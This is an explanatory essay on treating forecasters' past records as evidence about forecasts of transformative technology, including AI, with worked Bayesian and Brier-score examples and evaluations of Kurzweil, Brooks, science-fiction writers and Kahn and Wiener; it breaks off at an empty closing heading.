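# Using one's own forecasting track record as evidence when forecasting transformative technology

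## What a forecasting record can be evidence of

People who forecast that a technology will remake society have usually made such forecasts before, and many of the earlier ones failed. During the twentieth century, physicists, engineers and novelists forecast fusion power, molecule-sized machinery, cities in space and thinking computers, often with a date attached. Using a track record as evidence means treating a person's old forecasts as data about how much to trust their current ones. Readers and critics judge other people's forecasts this way, and careful forecasters have to judge their own the same way. Most of the recent cases involve artificial intelligence. A forecaster with a very poor record on *when* things happen can have a respectable record on *whether* they happen, and many arguments over famous forecasters come from confusing the two.

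### Terms

A transformative technology is one that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, or end it. Steam power is the familiar example. The threshold comes from writing on AI. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Leo (2022), editing an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, applied the same threshold to developments of any kind.

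This is a much higher bar than the word "transformative" ordinarily suggests. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that most people misread the definition, and he charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history to show the size of change he meant. The jump after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's reading in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), electricity falls short of the bar because it changed daily life everywhere but did not by itself alter the nature of civilisation as farming had. They class nuclear weapons as transformative in a narrower sense, for warfare and international relations, but these weapons meet the definition used here because they could end a society.

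A strict definition of "transformative" matters when someone scores forecasts. Suppose a consultant wrote in 2018 that AI would transform business within a few years. She can claim she was right under a loose definition, but under a strict one, either her forecast failed or she never made a forecast of that kind.

A forecast is a claim about the future that a later observation could settle, such as "there is a 70% chance of rain here tomorrow." This example gives an event, a date and a probability. Many older technology forecasts lack the date, the probability or both.

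A track record consists of all the forecasts by a person, group or method that anyone can now check, whether they were right or wrong. A weather presenter's record for last year includes every evening's forecast, the wrong ones as well as the one for a storm that only she predicted.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Open Philanthropy's *glossary of terms* gives the case of someone whose 30% predictions come true about 30% of the time. For the presenter, it should rain on roughly seven in ten of the days to which she gave 70%. (Calibration is only part of skill. A presenter who announced the town's long-run frequency of rain every single evening would be well calibrated and no help at all in deciding whether to take an umbrella.)

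A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate, which is how often the event happens in that set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of J. Doe, an American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died that year, so his chance of dying was 0.87%. If he was 75 or older, the better class is the 16.6 million Americans of that age, of whom 1.36 million died, which puts his chance at 8.2%. Changing the reference class raises the estimate for the same man by a factor of more than nine. One can also choose among reference classes for a forecaster, sorting past forecasts by subject, by distance in time or by how far they departed from the opinion of their day.

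### From the record to the present forecast

A record bears on a present forecast only if the record is more probable (or less) supposing "this forecaster is reliable here" than supposing "this forecaster is not reliable here". If both suppositions make the record equally probable, it is no evidence either way, however long or embarrassing it may be. This is a special case of a general principle about evidence. The philosopher Ian Hacking stated it in 1965, and Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), written by a critic, treats it as an assumption that needs defending. Within the Bayesian approach, which takes degrees of belief to be probabilities, it follows directly from Bayes' rule. In odds form the rule is:

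posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before one looks at the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A medical example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, a writer on AI risk whose own forecasting record is a matter of dispute:

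- One patient in five is sick (odds 1:4), and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy (ratio 3:1).
- After a positive test the odds are 1×3 : 4×1, or 3:4, which is a probability of about 43%.

The same reasoning applies to a forecaster, with "reliable on questions of this kind" in place of "sick" and the record in place of the test result. It makes some familiar arguments from track records much weaker. Someone who predicted in 1990 that computers would get faster was right, but a poor forecaster would very probably have been right too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A miss that nearly every well-informed person shared is weak evidence for the same reason. The subject of the past forecasts also matters. A forecaster's errors about the price of solar panels may be equally probable whether or not he understands machine learning, and if so, they give no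 reason to trust his machine learning forecasts less.

A forecasting record can be useful evidence even though nobody can work out the exact probability that an unreliable forecaster would produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that when hypotheses are too vague to fix the likelihoods, it may still be possible to put upper and lower bounds on their ratio. Those bounds are often enough to show which way to update and roughly how far. For example, a record that favours "unreliable" by between two and five to one supports a modest increase in the probability that the forecaster is unreliable.

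A forecaster's track record affects one's belief in two steps, and critics tend to skip the second. The record changes one's estimate of her reliability, and that estimate changes how much weight her forecast gets. A bad record therefore moves one's belief back towards what it would have been without the forecast, but no further. It would be evidence that the forecast is false only if her claims came true less often than comparable claims she never made, and such forecasters are rare.

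### Direction, date and confidence

This report has so far used "reliable" too broadly. A forecaster can be right or wrong about the direction of change (whether a machine is possible, or whether a trend will rise or fall), about the date, and about how much confidence the forecast deserved.

A hypothetical forecaster in 1990 predicts that each of ten devices will be on sale by 2000. Two of them are, and by 2020 nine are. Her record is nine out of ten on direction and two out of ten on dates. These outcomes alone can't show whether her confidence was well calibrated. If she gave each device a 90% chance of meeting its date, she was far too confident. If she gave each a 20% chance, her calibration was as good as ten cases can show, and it would be a mistake to criticize her for the eight misses.

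Muehlhauser thinks that real futurists roughly fit this description. In *Futurism's Track Record* he reports that educated opinion nearly always underestimates what will become technically feasible, while futurists judge feasibility far better but are often too optimistic about timing. These are his impressions from reading old predictions and histories of invention, and he says that a systematic survey would be welcome. When nobody has yet shown whether a technology is possible, he looks at which way informed opinion has been drifting. He therefore leaned towards early believers in human-level AI, such as Alan Turing, before the question was settled. That may have been a sensible bet, but it raises the futurists' score on direction by counting in their favour a claim that had not yet come true.

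A more general problem with giving credit for direction is that it becomes easier to earn the longer one waits, because a forecast that something "will exist one day" never quite fails while there is still time for it to come true. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, is an example. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky finds him too aggressive overall, with some notable hits. Karnofsky expects Kurzweil to look prescient and a little early if advanced AI does transform this century, and quite wrong if it doesn't. The part of Kurzweil's record that matters most for AI is therefore still unresolved, and a critic who judges it now, either way, is assuming the answer to the question that the record was supposed to help with.

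Forecasting the direction of a transformative technology involves predicting both whether it will work and what it will do to society. The definition of "transformative" depends on the second. Muehlhauser found that futurists, like everyone else, show little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences of inventions or which of them will make commercial sense. A commenter on his post gave the example of airships. Writers imagined them long before anyone flew one, and were right that they could fly. But they also expected airships to capture cities and destroy navies, and those predictions failed because of details such as wind drag and the strength of the frame. A good record of predicting which technologies will work is therefore evidence that a forecast technology will be built, but much weaker evidence that it will matter as much as the forecaster expects.

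*The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is one of the best-known works of professional futurism and the standard case for judging forecasters' confidence. By Karnofsky's account, a 2002 assessment judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as claiming 90–95% certainty, so he concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but he thinks they were able to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He sees a recurring pattern in which people get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but look foolish because they presented them as near-certain.

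Karnofsky's distinction seems correct, and it changes what one should do with the record. A reader can correct for overconfidence by treating Kahn's confident forecasts as perhaps a coin toss, but no correction would help if the forecasts contained no information. The 45% figure can't show by itself which was the case, since it would be a fine score if the claims were surprising and a dismal one if they were obvious. The evidence for overconfidence is also weaker than it would be if the two men had written down probabilities, because it rests on Muehlhauser's reading of how sure they meant to sound.

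Low stated confidence protects a forecaster from her own misses. Muehlhauser recorded Open Philanthropy's view in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. If it doesn't arrive by then, that will count very little against someone who said exactly 10%, because she gave that outcome a 90% chance.

### Cowen's challenge

Much of the recent argument about futurists' records goes back to a question from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University: "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" He added that one must not pick out the thinkers who are famous because they got some big things right. The question appeared in *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* (2022), a Marginal Revolution blog post written just after Russia had put its nuclear forces on alert. Cowen ranked nuclear war as by far the larger danger. He argued that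 nuclear weapons already work, whereas the case for dangerous AI depends on technical progress that he would not take for granted on any timescale, least of all for "exotic" claims about the next few decades.

Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history, reports that the challenge is a common reason people doubt him. In his account of it, even a reader who finds no particular flaw in an argument about the far future should perhaps doubt that humans can say anything useful on the subject, and should instead work on reducing present suffering or improving humanity's general capabilities.

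In the terms of Bayes' rule, Cowen is asking about the prior odds. Without criticising any one forecaster's record, he asks how common reliable long-range forecasters are among everyone who has tried, and his condition is meant to stop anyone from estimating that base rate from the most successful ones. The question is fair, though the post gives no data to answer it. A low base rate would not obviously be a reason for calm, because poor forecasting widens the range of things that might happen, including bad ones. Cowen himself observes that a week earlier the conventional wisdom was that Russia would make at most a limited move into Ukraine, and he treats that failure of foresight as a reason to worry more about nuclear war. He later applied the doubt more evenly. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023) describes him as urging "radical uncertainty" about AI against people who make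 broad judgements about whether it will be good or bad.

Writers who take up the challenge give three kinds of answer.

One argument from a track record is that past errors discredit present claims. If people who made this sort of forecast were mostly wrong, the next such forecast deserves little belief, however convincing it sounds. *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* makes this argument against longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. It counts communist revolutions among earlier movements that accepted terrible harm for the sake of a distant good.

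Another view is that anyone who makes bold claims will get some wrong. To test this, Karnofsky commissioned a study that scored the predictions of three science-fiction writers. He thinks a hit rate near one half on hard questions is good enough for forecasts about AI to deserve serious attention.

The last is that the record is irrelevant once the argument can be checked. Karnofsky came close to this in a letter that Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He gave his grounds, said he could not see how to get much below a one-in-three chance of transformative AI this century, and asked anyone far below that figure to explain why. Some of those grounds can be inspected directly, such as extrapolations of economic growth. Others are surveys of experts and the forecasting site Metaculus, whose value depends on how good such forecasters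 have been, so track records still matter. Whether an argument can be checked also depends on the reader. Cowen had linked to a long essay on the AI arguments in his February post, and he said the subject was so complicated it made his head hurt.

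## Recovering and scoring one's old forecasts

Few people keep a list of their forecasts, so most would have to rely on memory to use their record as evidence. This is a serious problem because hindsight bias tends to make people remember their old forecasts as closer to the truth than they were.

### What people remember predicting

The classic demonstration of hindsight bias is Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen* (technical report 1974, journal article 1975). Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, credits it and a companion study with launching research on the bias.

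In February 1972, just before President Nixon flew to China, the two psychologists asked students in Jerusalem to give a probability for each of fifteen possible outcomes of the trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the United States setting up a permanent diplomatic mission in Peking. Students in Jerusalem and Beersheba did the same for fifteen outcomes of Nixon's trip to the Soviet Union that May. An unannounced second questionnaire, given two weeks later to some groups and three to six months later to others, asked them to write down the same probabilities again. Students who had forgotten a number were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. A last questionnaire asked which outcomes they believed had happened.

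Fischhoff and Beyth then checked whether each student mostly remembered giving higher or lower probabilities than they really had. Random errors would have split the students about evenly. For events that students believed had happened, 67% mostly remembered giving higher probabilities after two weeks, and 84% did after three to six months, though the difference between the two delays falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was much weaker for events that students believed had not happened. Only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities, which could easily be chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people notice non-events less, and that these trips were in any case known for how little came of them.

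Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical answers. According to these lines, a student who had given an outcome a 30% chance would later remember giving it about 65% if she thought it had happened, and about 26% if she thought it hadn't. The 65% figure is rough because few of the outcomes that students considered improbable happened.

This kind of error removes the surprises from a record. Of the outcomes the students had originally given a 5% chance, 16% happened, but hardly any of the outcomes they remembered putting below 30% did. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gave an event 30%, saw it happen, and remembers having said 50%. He resolves to be better prepared for 50% events, and the next 30% event catches him unprepared again. Fischhoff later wrote more generally, in a passage quoted in *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that people who underestimate how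 much the past surprised them test their own rules too weakly to find a reason to change them.

Stating a forecast does not seem to help people remember it accurately. Another 64 students, who had made no predictions, tried to reconstruct what they would have said before the trips, and their answers were skewed in the same direction to about the same extent. This comparison is rougher because it compares their answers with other people's predictions, but it suggests that forecasters need a written record they can look up. The experiment covered months, whereas technology forecasts take years or decades to resolve, and there is no reason to expect memory to be more accurate over longer periods.

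A forecaster who kept no log can recover part of her record from dated material such as articles, emails, lecture slides and bets. She should not score forecasts that she only remembers making.

### From an old sentence to a grade

Grading an old forecast takes several decisions, and the grader should make them before working out what each would do to the total.

The original wording has to stay, however clumsy, and vague terms should be read as a reader would have understood them at the time. Stuart Armstrong (2013), then a researcher at Oxford, gave similar rules in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* to volunteers grading Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from 1999. He told them to ask how someone in 1999 would have pictured a future in which people "routinely" use mobile phones. He also asked whether a person who believed the forecast in 1999 could have profited from it. His example of a forecast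 that fails is "Two mighty towers will fall". After September 2001 it looks like a brilliant prediction, but a reader in 1999 might have expected two institutions to decline, or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*.

Deadlines cause a similar problem. The grader uses the original date if there is one. When a forecast has only "soon", the grader can make it right or wrong by choosing the deadline afterwards, so such forecasts belong in a separate count. A grace period is reasonable as long as every forecast gets the same one. Armstrong allowed two years because he thought Kurzweil had squeezed many of his forecasts into a ten-year format.

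Several outsiders grading separately are better judges of old forecasts than the forecaster, who knows best what she meant but also has the most to gain from a generous reading. Their disagreements show how much the grade depends on the grader. They also need a rule for forecasts that are partly right, such as one that predicted the right event but got its size wrong. Any rule will do if they publish the score both with and without partial credit.

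### A Brier score for five forecasts

The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts that come with probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that in 2030 a bold forecaster called Ruth makes five forecasts for the end of 2035, and that someone records what well-informed people think about the same questions at the time. Everything in the table is invented.

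| Forecast for the end of 2035 | Ruth | Happened? | Ruth's squared gap | Informed opinion | Opinion's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries cost half their 2030 price | 80% | yes | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Airliners fly with one pilot | 70% | yes | 0.09 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Shops sell a robot that folds laundry | 60% | no | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Cultured meat is as cheap as beef | 40% | yes | 0.36 | 10% | 0.81 |
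| A fusion plant supplies a city | 30% | no | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.188** | | **0.352** |

Sam is more careful. He forecasts that in 2035 new phones will hold more data than in 2030 and that nobody will be living on Mars, and he makes three similar forecasts. He gives each 95%, and all five come true. His Brier score is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, which is about 75 times better than Ruth's.

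The algebra shows why Sam wins. If an event really has probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is her squared error. It is zero when she states the true probability, so the Brier score gives her no reason to exaggerate or hedge. The term p(1 − p) depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.0475 for a 95% chance. A perfect forecaster who takes on uncertain questions will therefore usually score worse than a mediocre one who avoids them.

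The remedy is to compare each forecaster with a baseline on the same questions. This is commonly done by dividing the forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's and subtracting the result from 1. Ruth gets 1 − 0.188/0.352, or 0.47, meaning that her error was 47% lower than that of informed opinion. If informed opinion was also at 95% on Sam's questions, he gets 0, because his forecasts added nothing to it.

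Five forecasts are too few for much confidence in these results. If cultured meat had stayed expensive, Ruth's Brier score would have improved to 0.148, but her advantage over informed opinion would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.23, because informed opinion would also have been correct.

The baseline is the hardest part to get for real forecasts. Nobody asked well-informed people in 1999 for their probabilities on most of what futurists were predicting, and anyone who estimates those probabilities now already knows the outcomes. Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. Suppose an author writes that a hundred things "will" happen and 42 of them do. His Brier score is 0.47 if the grader reads "will" as 90%, and 0.28 if she reads it as 60%. Counting hits and misses is more honest for books like that.

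### Six grades for Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and later. His admirers often say that his predictions are 86% accurate, a figure that comes from his own scoring. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from that book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The 86% counts the first two groups as correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier self-assessment in which he divided the book's predictions into 108 items and counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94% in total.

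Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated Kurzweil's 86% accuracy score and said it covered his predictions since the 1990s, although it covers only predictions for one year, from one book. Diamandis cited a list of predictions on Wikipedia. The software engineer Dan Luu checked that list as it stood when Diamandis wrote and found 7% of it accurate. Luu and Kurzweil graded different lists, although people often compare the 7% and the 86% as if they were scores for the same predictions.

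Armstrong's gradings make for a fairer comparison. He split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 assessments of them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, reports that 42% of the assessments were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia and given nearly the same instructions, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of Forbes also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong.

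*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (Armstrong, 2020) repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Armstrong told volunteers to judge the statements against the world as it was in 2019 and to ignore the pandemic, which had suddenly moved much teaching online, as Kurzweil had expected. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% of the assessments were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

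| Grader | What they graded | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | The same statements, less one | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | The Wikipedia list | 7% |

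Kurzweil's main defence is that critics ignore how small his timing errors are. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, by 2029. If that happens in 2033 instead, he says, Kapor will win the bet, but Kurzweil's picture of the future will still have been essentially correct, because his critics expected it to take centuries or never happen. This is a fair point about direction, but it explains very little of the difference between 86% and 42%. Removing the 12 late predictions from Kurzweil's correct column only lowers his score to 78%, and Armstrong's volunteers had already allowed him two extra years.

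More of the difference probably comes from how he reads ordinary words. He had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people clip iPods to their sleeves and a company sells a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and marked this essentially correct partly because one chip may contain several processors. These readings aren't absurd, but each is broader than what a reader in 1999 would probably have understood, which makes the prediction easier to mark correct.

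The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. The same chapters yielded 108, 147 or 172 predictions, depending on who was counting. One of Armstrong's volunteers cited two adjoining sentences, the first saying that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel and the second that local roads are still mostly conventional. He marked the ambitious first claim false and the trivial second one true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two. A grader who counted the pair as a single prediction, true only if both parts held, would have given him zero. Armstrong had told his volunteers not to penalise triviality, which is sensible for measuring accuracy but lets easy statements raise the total. Many of the statements are also connected. If one guess about chip speed is wrong, several others fail with it, so there are far fewer than 172 independent tests.

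The graders may also disagree about the facts. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that volunteers might not know how widespread a new device already was, while Kurzweil might overestimate this. The commenter proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and seeing how many changed their marks. This test would separate ignorance from differences in interpretation.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own accuracy. The criticism of his self-assessment is well supported. Armstrong based the claim that he is an acceptable forecaster on the view that even 30% is far better than chance, but when readers asked what chance would be, he agreed that there was no decent way to establish it. Readers suggested other baselines. One had marked in his copy, as a schoolboy, which predictions he agreed with, and another proposed using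 the dated technology predictions that a self-professed psychic published in 1998 as a control group. The volunteers' 30–42% is the best available estimate of how often Kurzweil's ten-year predictions came true, but until somebody scores a comparison like these, nobody knows how much better that is than an ordinary well-informed guess.

### Two public scorecards

Kurzweil graded his forecasts a decade after making them, using rules he made up as he graded. Some forecasters have tried to do better by announcing their scoring rules before they start grading.

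The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a set of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Each has one of three labels: "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is his eighth review. He has never changed the original text. He judges that the predictions held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic, which he finds ironic because many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic.

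The weakness of this record is that most of the surviving predictions are of the "no earlier than" kind, which come true when nothing happens. In his mid-year review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark both as not wrong because he framed them as "no earlier than" 2032 and 2036. His "by" predictions are riskier and have done worse. For example, he predicted that frequent suborbital tourist flights would begin no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. The first part counts as accurate, but the second has failed.

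Not all of these predictions were as safe as Sam's, though. Brooks said in 2018 that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and he remembers people taking offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%. If informed opinion in 2018 expected faster progress, as he says, his forecast was more accurate. But that claim relies on his memory of what other people thought, which is the kind of evidence that hindsight bias distorts.

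Brooks also added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something close to what he predicted arrives sooner than he said it would. Waymo's taxis have no driver, but the company's staff can send instructions to a car that gets stuck, and Brooks argues that this is not what people were promising in 2018. He has a point, and he openly says he wants credit for accuracy in such cases. He did relax the requirement for one prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the largest American cities before 2028, and now counts services with remote helpers. He is still right under the looser requirement. In the same review he graded seven predictions ahead of their dates, which left 19 open.

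Each edition of the annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade in public a year later. They require each prediction to have a named event or threshold and a deadline, and they don't change the original wording. Of the 69 predictions they have graded so far, from the 2018 to 2025 editions, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partial and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit. This choice matters much more for the 2025 edition alone, which had two hits, five partials and three misses, for a score of either 20% or 45%. The writers advise readers to be suspicious of the partials, since they grade their own predictions. They print a reason for every verdict so that others can challenge it.

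They treat lateness far more strictly than Kurzweil does. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019 and kept that score even though chips had become central to the dispute by 2022, whereas Kurzweil would presumably have called the prediction essentially correct.

The short deadline makes these grades easier to trust, but it also limits the record to events a year away, whereas Brooks's covers the decades over which a transformative technology might arrive. The writers defend their 48% by saying that they mostly predicted unusual events, and that predicting nothing unusual would have scored well but been useless. This is probably true, but they give no baseline to show how unusual the events were. Neither they nor Brooks attach probabilities to their predictions, so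 no one can calculate a Brier score for either record or check whether the forecasters were well calibrated.

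## Borrowing other people's records when one's own is short

Someone who forecasts the world of 2060 seldom has an equally long-range forecast that is old enough to check. Even Brooks still has 19 unresolved predictions from 2018. Luu wanted to judge people who now predict events 10 to 50 years away, but few of them have a record of their own, so in his 2022 essay on futurists he scored people who made similar predictions decades ago.

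A forecaster can use the success rate in other people's records as a first estimate of her own. This is difficult because reported success rates for technology forecasts range from 3% to 76%.

### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky commissioned the study of science-fiction writers mentioned earlier from Arb Research, a consultancy, after finding little systematic research on futurists. He wanted people who had made reasonably thoughtful predictions about things somewhat like advanced AI, but who weren't famous for having been right. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three" and looked up who they were: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He ran a quick search to see whether their predictions seemed relevant, but he says he tried nobody else and rejected nobody.

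Arb ignored the fiction and gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. It searched them for predictions by pattern-matching and by reading, and contractors helped it grade each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". It also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The results are therefore better evidence about direction than about timing.

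The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The last column is recalculated with every unclear case counted as a failure.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, unclear cases left out | Share right, unclear cases counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

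Karnofsky writes that Asimov got about half of his predictions right and Heinlein closer to 35%, both slightly higher than Karnofsky's own figures. Leech (2022), writing for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

The writers differ more on hard predictions, those with a difficulty of 4 or 5. Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 and 10, and Heinlein 1 and 16. Arb's graders judged difficulty long after the event, so hindsight bias probably makes these records look worse than they should. People who know that something happened tend to think it was always likely, so graders would tend to rate a correct prediction as easier than it was and leave it out of the hard group.

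Some of Asimov's correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works, and that people would use the screens of their telephones to study documents and read books. But he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke thought in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein was certain to be right once and wrong once about the common cold, because he predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

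Forecasters of AI today usually make hard, dated claims about technology. Arb's data contain only 25 such predictions from all three writers, of which 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 unclear. Four of Asimov's ten were unclear, so his record of five right and one wrong is less impressive than it looks.

Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got it to correct, and some of the resulting arguments show how much its grades depend on interpretation. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years from then, which Arb marked wrong. A reader objected that Sputnik flew eight years later. One of the data collectors replied that the passage is about an elderly aunt with a weak heart who retires to the Moon, so Heinlein must have meant space travel for ordinary people. The same reader objected to a mark in Heinlein's favour, for predicting that a continent-wide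 radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had apparently marked this right because autopilots exist. It changed the grade to "ambiguous" and paid the reader, who still considered the prediction plainly wrong. The reader and the data collector never agreed about a third prediction, that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door for whoever paid for it. The data collector read this as a promise of cheap tickets, while the reader took it to mean that money was the only obstacle left.

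Because Heinlein has only 60 clear grades, each reversal moves his score by more than 1.5 percentage points. These disputes don't all favour one side, so they aren't strong evidence that the total is biased, but they do make it imprecise.

A partial replication had a similar result. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in a single newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 15 predictions where Arb had found 14. Spicer matched ten of Arb's predictions to the model's, and seven of those ten got the same grade. However, the model's grades were generally harsher than Arb's, and Spicer had adjusted his instructions several times to bring them closer, so the agreement is weaker than it seems.

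### Professional futurists

Unlike the three novelists, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were professional forecasters. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn co-founded, and listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) describes how Richard Albright scored the list in a 2002 paper.

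Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to independently rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 a prediction that hadn't come true yet, a 4 a wrong prediction, and a 5 a prediction that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that threshold, which is the figure mentioned earlier.

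This rule is stricter than it looks. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although nearly all the judges thought it had come true. A 1 from another judge can offset the 3, so the rule also favours spectacular successes over forecasts that are merely correct.

The forecasts the judges accepted most often included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to home receivers. They least often accepted human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and an inexpensive missile defence. The judges varied greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, and they disagreed most about loosely worded ones. For example, Kahn and Wiener had predicted "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which would be hard to call clearly false in any century.

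Muehlhauser's charge that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident depends on what they meant by one sentence. They wrote that for each of their 100 forecasts, one could find a responsible opinion that success before 2000 had a great likelihood, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the forecasts to come true, or that they considered 90–95 of them fairly likely, at perhaps 65–90% each.

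Muehlhauser chooses the first reading because of the book's next list, 25 "less likely" possibilities that Kahn and Wiener call even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If the first hundred were all more likely than these, each must have been above 83%. The argument is ingenious, but it assumes that Kahn and Wiener chose such phrases with care, even though they said they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. The charge of overconfidence doesn't really depend on this argument, since 45% would be a poor result on the milder reading too.

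As Muehlhauser notes, the score also lacks a baseline, because nobody polled experts in 1967 on the same hundred innovations.

Academic studies of other forecasts have the same weakness. Fye and colleagues assessed technology forecasts in 2013, and Kott and Perconti assessed 20- to 30-year forecasts of military technology in 2018. Karnofsky gives overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% for two papers from this literature. He had read only their abstracts, and he says the numbers are hard to interpret without a sense of how difficult the predictions were. A forecast that armies will have better night vision and one that soldiers will wear powered armour would each count as one prediction.

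### Sixty years of dates for AI

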